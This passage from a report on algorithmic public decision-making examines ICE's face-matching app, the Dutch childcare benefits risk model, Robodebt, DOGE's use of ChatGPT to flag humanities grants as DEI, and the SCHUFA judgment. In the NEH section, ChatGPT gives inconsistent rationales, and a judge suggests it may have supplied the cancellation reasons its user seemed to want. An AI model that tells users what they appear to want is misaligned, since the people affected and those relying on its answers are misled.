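ICE has confused identity with deportability before. In 2025 it wrongly concluded that a US citizen "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity", according to a letter from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, and 24 other organisations (EPIC (2025)). Confirming a citizen's identity cannot make him deportable. News of the case appeared in April 2025, two months before Mobile Fortify became public, so it is not evidence of an error by the app.

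A case in Oregon concerned the first question, who someone was. According to testimony in federal court, two scans of one woman with the app produced two different names. At least one was wrong, unless the government had recorded her under both. Biometric Update's *Mobile Fortify* page says the litigation brought the app under scrutiny. One woman's scans are too few to establish an error rate, but even a low rate would affect many people. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, 100,000 uses would have given agents 1,000 wrong names.

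A scan can also help the person scanned. Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident, told agents he was a US citizen but had no identification with him. They handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked vehicle and scanned his face, then released him after confirming his citizenship, according to the Illinois lawsuit. The app may have shortened his detention, but it also let agents settle his status after detaining him. Illinois argues that they should have had lawful grounds before collecting his biometric data.

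### How CBP treats a doubtful match

EPIC and the other groups contrast ICE with CBP, which they say does not treat a face match as definitive. When there is a problem with a match, CBP checks other sources, mainly federal identity documents. The groups cite CBP's rule on collecting biometric data from people entering and leaving the country.

This shows that the app's developer has a procedure for doubtful matches, but the comparison partly reflects a difference in settings. International travellers normally carry passports, and officers can take them aside while they check. Someone stopped on a pavement may have no documents, and a phone picture may be worse than one from a fixed camera. These differences make a street match less reliable, which is a reason to check it more.

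CBP agents also use the app away from the border. The Illinois lawsuit describes Border Patrol agents, who belong to CBP, stopping two teenagers near a high school in Aurora. One teenager said he was a citizen but had no identification. An agent then asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" CBP's careful procedure for travellers may therefore not apply when its agents stop people on the street.

### Lawsuits, bills and use by local police

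Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government on 12 January 2026. They argue that Congress allowed DHS to collect biometric data inside the country only from people already in removal proceedings, but that agents now scan people to find out whether there is a reason to detain them. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that they also accuse DHS of exceeding its powers and violating privacy rights under the Illinois constitution. The court appears not to have ruled on the app by early December 2026.

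A separate lawsuit by people who observe ICE operations in Maine concerns the records the agency keeps. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court documents show how those records can feed CBP's border screening. If a false match entered such a record, it could still affect the person long after the street encounter.

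On 25 September 2026, five Democrats and allies reintroduced a bill in Congress to stop federal agencies acquiring biometric surveillance systems. It would also withhold some federal grants from states that did not adopt similar bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Agencies could use such systems only if Congress explicitly authorised them (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

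Agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times by early 2026, and ICE has planned to extend the technology to local police. More than 1,000 state and local agencies have agreements to help with immigration enforcement, and the version described in the September 2025 privacy document could reach all of them. As of June 2026, it was unclear how ICE would train local officers or whether anyone could challenge a false match.

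CBP had already released another app, Mobile Identify, for local police in November 2025, though it later disappeared from Google's app store. After scanning a face, the app reportedly showed an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, without detailed information about the person. A local officer would therefore have much less to check than an ICE agent who sees a name and birth date and can ask questions that might expose a false match.

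## Dutch childcare benefits: risk flags applied under a disputed reading of the law

Dutch parents who use a registered nursery or childminder can claim a benefit towards the cost. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used software to choose which claims its staff would check by hand. The staff did not see the software's score and decided each claim themselves, so they relied on the software far less than an ICE agent relies on a face match. They still demanded large sums from families who owed little or nothing, because the office told them to apply a rule that could cost a family a whole year's benefit over a small unpaid amount.

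The office pays the benefit in advance, based on the family's expected income and childcare hours, and corrects the amount later. Parents pay the rest of the bill, known as their own contribution, and poorer families contribute less. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the office in 2020.

### How the model chose claims

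The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains the software, called the risk classification model. Each month, before payments went out, the office's main computer system drafted decisions on claims for childcare and rent benefit. The model scored each draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff received only as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to check, so whether a given score led to a check could depend on how busy they were that month.

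The office built the model from past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave most weight to the features that best separated the two groups. For childcare benefit, these included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, the type of care and its distance from home. A low parental contribution to childcare costs often raised the score considerably. The office later retrained the model partly on claims the model had selected, which can reinforce its earlier pattern of selection, but it also used some claims picked at random.

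Another input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry says the office included this input because of a benefit fraud involving Bulgarians and because staff had found more mistakes in claims by foreigners. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score but could not by itself put a claim on the list. The input became less useful as the model received more examples of correct claims from foreigners, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

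A second input was linked to nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reported that the model used the age of a person's citizen service number to estimate how long they had lived in the Netherlands. The people it selected were disproportionately single, poor and without Dutch nationality. They typically scored high on several features, so removing any one feature would probably have left most of them on the list.

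Reviewers knew neither the score nor the reason for the check. This kept them from anchoring on a high score, just as hiding the family's score does for investigators in Allegheny County. But they also could not test the suspicion behind the flag, for example by finding an innocent reason for a long journey to a childminder. Instead, they checked the whole claim against the legal conditions.

### From a flag to a demand for repayment

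The flag affected families before anyone had reviewed their claims. Parents making a new claim got no money until a reviewer had finished, which sometimes took months. Those who had asked for an increase kept getting the old amount but had to wait for the rest, even though they might already owe the nursery for the extra hours.

If something looked wrong, the reviewer wrote to the parent to ask for documents. If the parent did not answer fully, the law required the office to send a reminder and wait for the reminder's deadline to pass before stopping the benefit. In some procedures, the office stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder. The ministry also admits that parents wrongly lost money when the office failed to record documents they had sent.

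Staff later examined a sample of these files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer). Of 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and reviewers had stopped, reviewers had asked for documents in 92. They recorded no complete answer in 88 of those 92 cases and had sent a reminder in only six of the 88.

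Parents who did reply could lose everything over a small gap in their payments. The following figures are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Illustration, one year | All-or-nothing reading | Proportional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare bill | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Benefit paid in advance (90%) | €10,800 | €10,800 |
| Own contribution due | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Own contribution paid | €1,100 | €1,100 |
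| Benefit the family is entitled to | €0 | €10,710 (90% of €11,900) |
| Family must repay | €10,800 | €90 |

Both columns show the same undisputed €100 shortfall in the family's payments. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the parents had no right to any benefit because they had not paid the full bill, even though the nursery had already received €11,900. Repaying €10,800 over two years would take €450 a month from a family whose income might be below €20,000.

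The debt could then affect other years and other benefits. The office could deduct it from the family's rent and healthcare benefits. In 91 of the 100 stopped claims in the sample, reviewers also marked the family for "different treatment", which sent every later claim or change straight to manual review.

The office could reclaim a family's benefit over a payment shortfall that the office itself had caused. In one case described by Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the office suddenly stopped a family's benefit in 2014. The family could no longer pay for childcare from September to December, and the office then reclaimed the 2014 benefit because the family had not paid all its childcare costs.

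### Who had to prove what

People who claim a benefit normally have to show that they qualify. Parents have the invoices and bank statements, and an office with hundreds of thousands of claimants cannot collect them all itself. But the burden becomes much heavier if the office stops the money first, does not explain what is missing, or treats silence as proof that the family had no right to the benefit. A parent may fail to answer because the claim was false, because the letter went to an old address, or because a childminder went out of business and left no records.

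The worst known examples came from CAF 11, a fraud investigation into a childminding agency. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of 235 parents. It expected them to prove their entitlement but did not tell them which information it needed, according to Nextens, and some had to repay more than €10,000.

Requests to families selected by the model seem to have been clearer. In the sample, the office's own employees judged that 441 of 448 letters about childcare claims stated plainly what the parent should send. A clear letter is of limited help to someone who cannot read Dutch well, but the figure suggests that checks prompted by the model did not generally involve vague demands. Missing reminders were a more common problem, though reviewers sent reminders even less often in the childcare checks used for comparison, with 14 for 197 incomplete answers.

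Parents who objected often succeeded. They objected or asked for a revision in 67 of the 600 sampled childcare cases, and succeeded in 46. But few people objected. Across both benefits, the almost 93,000 claims selected by the model led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. It was also easier to correct a missing invoice through an objection than to overturn a rule that the country's highest administrative court had approved.

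### The all-or-nothing reading in court

That court, part of the Council of State (Raad van State), approved the office's reading in 2011. Van Ettekoven, who led the court's judicial division, cited the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time as reasons for the decision. The judges treated the rule as binding until 2019, which left them no room to ask whether the result was proportionate. He accepts that they stayed too long in a "strict groove", but also attributes the harm to failures by the legislature and the benefits office.

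Critics answered that neither the wording nor the purpose of the law required parents to lose the entire benefit. Their argument is stronger, because the judges eventually adopted a proportional reading without waiting for parliament to change the law. The office's defence is stronger for individual employees than for the organisation. A reviewer could hardly be expected to overrule the highest court. But the office had chosen its reading before the court approved it, and kept asking judges to uphold it after its effects had become clear.

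In one case from the CAF 11 investigation, the office refused a family's benefit for the whole of 2013 over a payment gap of €115. According to an MP's question published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the office had promised at a hearing in October 2018 to recheck the bank statements and accept the consequences if the family had paid enough. It then upheld the full refusal because of the gap. In April 2019 the Council of State ordered the office to pay the benefit for 2013 and 2014.

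The court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in two rulings on 23 October 2019. One held that parents who had paid part of their childcare costs could be entitled to part of the benefit. The other, analysed by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), required the office to weigh the interests involved, including the consequences for the family. The judges said the many cases before them had shown how serious those consequences were. Two months later, the Ministerie van Financiën's decree *Toeslagen. Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019) set out how to calculate a partial benefit.

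The Raad van State later reviewed its own conduct and concluded that it could and should have changed its approach earlier. It apologised for failing to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect.

### Why a human reviewer could not correct the error

A careful reviewer of the invented family above would have read every invoice, correctly found that the parents had paid €1,100 instead of €1,200, and concluded that they must repay €10,800. A second reviewer would have reached the same result. The demand would also have been the same if the family had been chosen at random instead of by the model, because the error was in the instruction about what a €100 gap meant.

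Reviewers reduced or stopped 60% to 70% of the claims the software selected, and left the rest unchanged or raised them. They were not simply confirming its flags, and on questions of fact their review may often have been meaningful. But an agency that judged the model by the share of claims reduced or stopped would have counted the invented family as a success for both the software and the reviewer.

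The staff had some discretion. They could phone a parent or send a reminder, and they could decide not to mark a family for different treatment, since their instructions did not say exactly when to use the mark. These choices could prevent a mistaken finding that a parent had not paid, but could do little for a parent who really was €100 short unless the reviewer ignored the rule.

People who could consider the practice as a whole were better placed to object. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, was among the officials who warned early that it was treating parents unjustly, but her warning did not stop it.

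### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model delayed payments and led to more checks on foreigners and poor single parents, but it probably did not cause most of the large repayment demands. By January 2024, the office had found that about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected were recognised victims of the scandal. That is one in eight of the 44,000 victims recognised by October 2026. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the two counts come from different dates, but the model still did not select most victims. Many demands also concerned years before the model existed.

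The 2024 study tested whether reviewers treated families more harshly if the model had selected them. It compared 600 childcare claims selected by the model with 600 that the office had chosen because they involved large benefits, and made a similar comparison for rent benefit. Reviewers handled the two groups of childcare claims in much the same way. For claims selected by the model, they more often phoned parents or others involved (96 cases against 77), but also more often marked the family for different treatment (233 against 186). The study found no evidence that selection by the model led to harsher handling.

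This is useful evidence against the idea that a hidden score made reviewers hostile, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless. The researchers took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased claims from each source, so they could not compare how often the two selection methods led to a bad result. They also did not ask whether the decisions were right, and their test would find no difference between two equally harsh procedures. The rent comparison was weaker still, since reviewers had often checked the comparison group shortly before and had little reason to ask for documents again.

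The office also used the scores in fraud inquiries, although they rated the risk of a mistake rather than of dishonesty. A team that screened reports of possible fraud added the scores to its assessments and could pass them to fraud investigators, including those working on CAF cases. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the model had played no part in CAF cases, then corrected this in April 2022. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing scores with partner organisations had not led directly to cuts in benefits.

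Blacklists caused separate harm. The tax authority recorded suspicions in a system called the Fraud Signalling Facility, which it shut down in February 2020 because it broke data protection rules. In the 2024 sample, the office had registered 28 of 1,200 model-selected people there within a year, compared with 34 of 1,200 in the other group. Selection by the model does not seem to have made registration more likely.

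A more common label was "intent or gross negligence", which staff applied after about 12% of the childcare claims the model selected, compared with 1% of the rent claims. The label could prevent a family from getting a payment plan it could afford. For some periods, the office automatically applied it to debts above a certain amount. A family could therefore pay €100 too little, receive a demand for thousands because of the all-or-nothing rule, and then be treated as dishonest because the debt was so large.

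The strict reading of the law did more than the model to make minor mistakes ruinous. Without it, families would still have faced discriminatory checks and late payments, but many would have owed tens or hundreds of euros instead of thousands. Officials would have kept applying the same rule through the fraud teams and other checks even if there had been no model.

### What the regulator and the inquiries found

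The data protection authority began its investigation after a 2017 report that the office was recording applicants' second nationalities. In July 2020 it found three breaches of data protection law, two of them discriminatory, including the use of nationality in the model. The authority held that the office could have used less intrusive information and that treating applicants differently by nationality in the model was improper. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021.

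*Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of parliament's first inquiry, blamed the legislature, the administration and the courts. It found that judges had for years helped to sustain a harsh practice the law did not require.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concentrated on discrimination and called the use of nationality as an input racial profiling. According to a passage quoted in DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), the input revealed an assumption that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud or crime. The ministry's own account partly supports this, since it says the office added the input in response to a fraud by foreigners. The ministry replied that dual nationals counted as Dutch. That answers the charge that the office used this input to target people with a second nationality, but not the charge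 that it treated other foreigners as riskier.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) overstated the algorithm's role when, in a summary, it attributed false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the algorithm. The later count of 5,500 victims among the people selected does not support so large a role. Amnesty wrote before that count was available, and its finding of discrimination does not depend on it.

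A second parliamentary inquiry, into government fraud policy more broadly, reported in February 2024. It criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant risk indicators and not correcting for bias, and concluded that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that the office had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

### Who answered for it, and what redress has cost

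Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, although Mark Rutte remained prime minister and led the next government. The finance ministry had itself reported the benefits office to prosecutors for possible discrimination and extortion by officials, but in January 2021 prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. No official is known to have been convicted over the repayment demands. The fine came out of public money, so no individual decision-maker paid any of it.

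Missing documents have again raised the question of criminal responsibility. In spring 2026 the finance ministry rediscovered a data store holding tens of millions of files about the scandal, some of which it may have been required to give to the parliamentary inquiries. Victims filed a criminal complaint that September, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) reports that Eelco Eerenberg, a junior finance minister, refused for the time being to report his own officials, because nobody had established that they deliberately withheld anything.

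Palmen, the lawyer who had warned her employer, is now the junior minister in charge of redress. By October 2026 about 70,000 people had come forward and the state had recognised 44,000 as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. According to official answers to senators, published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the average award after the main assessment was about €40,400. Around 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000. The state had paid more than €1.7 billion in these awards by the end of 2025.

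The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, over €270,000 for each recognised parent. Parents do not receive all of that money, since it also covers debt relief, support services and assessing claims. Palmen wants to finish by the end of 2027, but a foundation that handles claims for additional damage was completing only about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

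The state may also be liable to the parents' children. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of a mother from whom the office had reclaimed large sums over eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the court considered the family's severe financial distress foreseeable and held that the state should have taken the children's interests into account. The judges stressed that the case was exceptional, so other children cannot assume they will win.

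### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed most human checks of the kind Dutch claimants still received. It compared the yearly income in tax office records with the fortnightly income people had reported while receiving benefits. If the figures seemed inconsistent, the system prompted the person to explain. When someone did not reply or could no longer find their payslips, it generally spread the yearly income evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the average.

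Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. If the records did not show when she had stopped work, averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The system could then demand money back unless she proved otherwise. Government staff used to do more to get pay records from employers, but the scheme left most of that work to recipients, sometimes years after they had left the job.

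Under Robodebt, a payslip could disprove this kind of debt, whereas the Dutch parents who were €100 short could not escape the all-or-nothing rule by proving what they had paid. Every Robodebt debt based only on averages also had a legal flaw. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an average does not establish. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began.

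In November 2019, one month after the Dutch reversal, the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for such a debt against Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient. It later agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In 2023, a royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". By then, the people affected had spent years trying to disprove their debts, without the government ever having to show that they owed the money.

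## Ending humanities grants with ChatGPT: a chatbot's answer to an undefined legal category

In March 2025 a US government employee asked ChatGPT which humanities grants had anything to do with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. Within weeks the government had ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The Dutch and Australian benefit offices applied rules that did not hold up in court, but their officials could say what the rules were.

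The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued in New York on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild and several grant holders sued separately 11 days later. Judge Colleen McMahon heard the cases together and ruled against the government in May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs what happened from emails, spreadsheets and the officials' sworn testimony.

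### The prompt

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants "to the maximum extent allowed by law". For each grant awarded since Joe Biden took office in January 2021, NEH staff rated the connection to DEI, "gender ideology" or environmental justice as high, medium, low or "not applicable".

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, met the NEH's leaders. Neither had earlier experience in government or in running grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The day after the meeting, the NEH sent them its staff's ratings.

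Fox then used ChatGPT to recheck grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 grant descriptions, according to the list of court exhibits that ACLS published. Each came with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a factual response of less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. It also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

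Some answers broke these instructions. One, about a history of plastics in American cities, was nearly 180 characters long and began "Yes. This description highlights". Either ChatGPT did not follow the prompt or Fox used more than one version of it.

ChatGPT received only the short description in the NEH's spreadsheet, not the application or the assessments by the experts who had recommended the grant. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read those documents either. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the descriptions thorough.

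The recheck could add grants to the suspect list but not remove any, because Fox marked every grant that staff had flagged as DEI. If staff had correctly rated 1,000 grants "not applicable" and ChatGPT wrongly answered "Yes" for 10% of them, the list would grow by 100 grants.

### From an answer to a termination letter

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. He sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, but nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the rationales.

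McDonald objected to some of them anyway. In an email on 1 April, he told Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project if its rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent the termination notices under McDonald's name from an address outside the NEH.

| Grants awarded under Biden | Number |
|---|---|
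| On DOGE's lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Ended after being marked as DEI | 1,057 |
| On the lists without a DEI mark | about 420 |
| Spared | about 40 |

The 1,057 grants appear to include those that NEH staff flagged as well as those that ChatGPT flagged, so ChatGPT probably flagged fewer than 1,057. McMahon does not count the two groups separately.

Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a DEI grant could not go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant. But a "No" gave little protection, because DOGE also put about 420 grants without a DEI mark on its lists and spared only about 40. McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". ChatGPT's answers therefore probably had little effect on most grants, since Fox and Cavanaugh would have ended them anyway. The answers mainly gave them a reason to write down, though they might have found it harder to cancel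 so many grants without one.

Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Fox was searching for grants to end, and he defended several of the answers when lawyers questioned him, so what looks like automation bias may have another explanation.

Grant holders had no chance to correct a mistake. One version of the notice, dated 1 April, said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that the NEH was redirecting its money towards the president's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a museum that received it would have had little reason to reply that its project had nothing to do with DEI.

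At first, the government did not reveal the method in court either. It produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025, McMahon ordered it to fill the gaps, and it produced about 3,700 more documents.

### What counted as DEI

Fox admitted that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. The effects are clearest in the grants he and McDonald disagreed about.

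One grant would have paid for a documentary on the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the film explored an event that had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed, explaining that the film was "focused on a singular race". McDonald did not think the film was DEI. Elsewhere in his testimony, he associated DEI with spending that advances a particular social or political point of view.

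The two men agreed on what the film was about but disagreed on whether a DEI grant is one that studies a minority or one that promotes a cause, so reading the full application would not have settled their dispute. Trump's order told agencies to look for recipients of money to provide or advance DEI programmes. That wording is closer to McDonald's reading than to the prompt, which asked whether a project related to DEI "at all".

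A second grant would have helped the University of Minnesota digitise old medical books with flaps so that readers could use the flaps on a screen. ChatGPT's rationale was that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant. Anyone who read the description could have caught this error, whatever their definition of DEI.

ChatGPT also did not use one consistent meaning of DEI. In hundreds of answers, it counted a project as DEI because the project concerned a particular race, sex or religion. In others, positive wording seems to have been enough. It counted recordings of Boston Pops concerts because they would share "valuable cultural heritage", and a museum of metalwork because it promoted understanding of its field. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reports that even a new heating and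 cooling system was flagged.

ChatGPT's answers on two projects about veterans came close to a controlled comparison. It answered "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature. The reason it gave for the "No" was that the programme focused on veterans. McMahon concluded that the answers differed because of the veterans' ethnicity.

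She also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, but nobody tested whether that happened here, and the West Texas answer shows that ChatGPT did not always answer "Yes". The words "at all" may explain the "Yes" answers just as well, because almost any humanities project has some connection with culture, identity or access.

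### A score with a fixed meaning

Kentucky's bail checklist gave every defendant the same points for the same answer, so a defence lawyer could dispute either the answer or the points. Researchers can check Allegheny County's score by counting the children whom courts later removed from home.

A "Yes" from ChatGPT could not be proved wrong by later events, because it was not a forecast, and there was no written definition to check it against. Nobcould calculate its error rate without first deciding what DEI meant. Each "Yes" came with an explanation that looked like a reason, but ChatGPT was not bound to apply the same reasoning to the next grant.

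DOGE could have written a definition, asked NEH staff to apply it to 50 grants, and compared their judgments with ChatGPT's. Cases such as the Boston Pops grant would probably have exposed the problem within an afternoon. Someone would also have had to take responsibility for the definition, and a lawyer might then have noticed how badly it fitted the NEH's statute. Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including minority cultures, and to give particular regard to underrepresented scholars.

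### What the court decided

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the terminations were unlawful for three reasons. They violated the First Amendment, because the government had withdrawn money from private speech over its apparent views and its association with the Biden administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the government had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end. Finally, DOGE had no legal authority to end NEH grants.

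The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context in the grant descriptions. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The facts plainly support McMahon, since Fox's question named the category he was looking for.

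None of the three reasons depended on ChatGPT's mistakes. Under McMahon's reading of the First Amendment, the government could not cancel the Colfax film's grant for being DEI even if everyone agreed that it was. A better prompt or a careful human reviewer might have saved the grants for the flap books and the Boston Pops, but the illegal criterion would have remained. The Dutch reviewers had the same problem when they checked invoices correctly under a wrong reading of the law.

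The government had a better argument that it does not have to subsidise every kind of speech and that a new administration can have new priorities. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to refuse subsidies for lobbying, and to keep family-planning money out of programmes that offer abortion. McMahon distinguished those cases because Congress itself had set the limits in them, whereas here Congress had told the NEH to support many of the subjects that DOGE penalised.

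Other judges may not agree with her. Appeals judges in a separate case about education grants questioned whether such cuts amounted to viewpoint discrimination, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*. Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings* reports that the Justice Department has argued in California that the First Amendment does not apply to competitively awarded grants.

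### Who made the decision

McDonald testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, because McDonald had written that the decision was DOGE's and could not explain why some grants survived. Fox had also cited "pressure from the top" when pressing McDonald to cooperate. Cavanaugh later admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House and called the message a tactic to speed things up.

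The judge described McDonald as powerless, which slightly understates his role. By her own account, he made one decision, which was to let DOGE use his name. He could have refused. Fox's message suggests that DOGE would have gone ahead anyway, but the letters would then have lacked the apparent approval of the one official whom Congress had put in charge of the agency's grants.

NEH staff, who knew the grants best, had already judged that the rechecked projects did not involve DEI. Fox overruled them using a chatbot's answer based on a short summary. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, told one grant holder that staff "didn't realize it was happening". But staff ratings had helped build the list, and McDonald testified that the ratings were meant to identify grants for possible termination.

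Fox and Cavanaugh bear most of the responsibility, but they personally owe nothing under the judgment. The lawsuits named them only in their official capacities and sought no damages, unlike the claim against Detective Kilmer in Kentucky.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and notify everyone affected, and she barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds, but she did not order it to pay. In 2025 the Supreme Court had indicated in emergency orders that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. McMahon held that her court could hear the constitutional claims as long as she did not award payment. That holding is probably the most vulnerable part of her ruling, though no appeals court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

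The grant holders may therefore need a second lawsuit to get their money. Some had already given up other income to do the work. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a 1962 temple theft, says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university as a condition of her $60,000 grant. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before her leave was due to start.

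## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision: the SCHUFA judgment and later rules

The judge in the NEH case held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications because officials had adopted them. In December 2023 the EU's highest court went further and treated a credit score produced by a company as itself a decision, even though a lender had formally refused the loan. The ruling interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

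### Article 22 and the person at the end

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision changes their legal position or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Courts read the right as a general ban, so organisations must comply even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

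The word "solely" seemed to offer an easy way around the ban. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 applications and a clerk confirms them all without opening a file. On a literal reading, a person made every decision, so the ban does not apply and the applicants lose the right to an explanation that comes with an automated decision.

Regulators had long resisted that reading. In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). But the warning covered only careless reviewers, so it did not help someone whose bank employed a careful one who nearly always followed the score.

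### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that compares people with others who share their characteristics to predict whether they will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

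The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if it meets three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the court read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score by profiling. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the CJEU held that the score itself had a significant effect.

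Under this reasoning, the decision is made before the bank employee sees the file. The employee can still matter, because a score that employees often disregard affects applicants less, but simply having an employee in the process no longer takes the score outside Article 22.

The judges also pointed out that the narrower reading could leave applicants unable to get an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would not be able to explain it either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

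The judgment still allows credit scoring, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid one. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation. A company that makes an influential score now has legal duties of its own, whereas American suppliers of face recognition software can still argue that they only supplied a list of candidates.

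### How much reliance is enough

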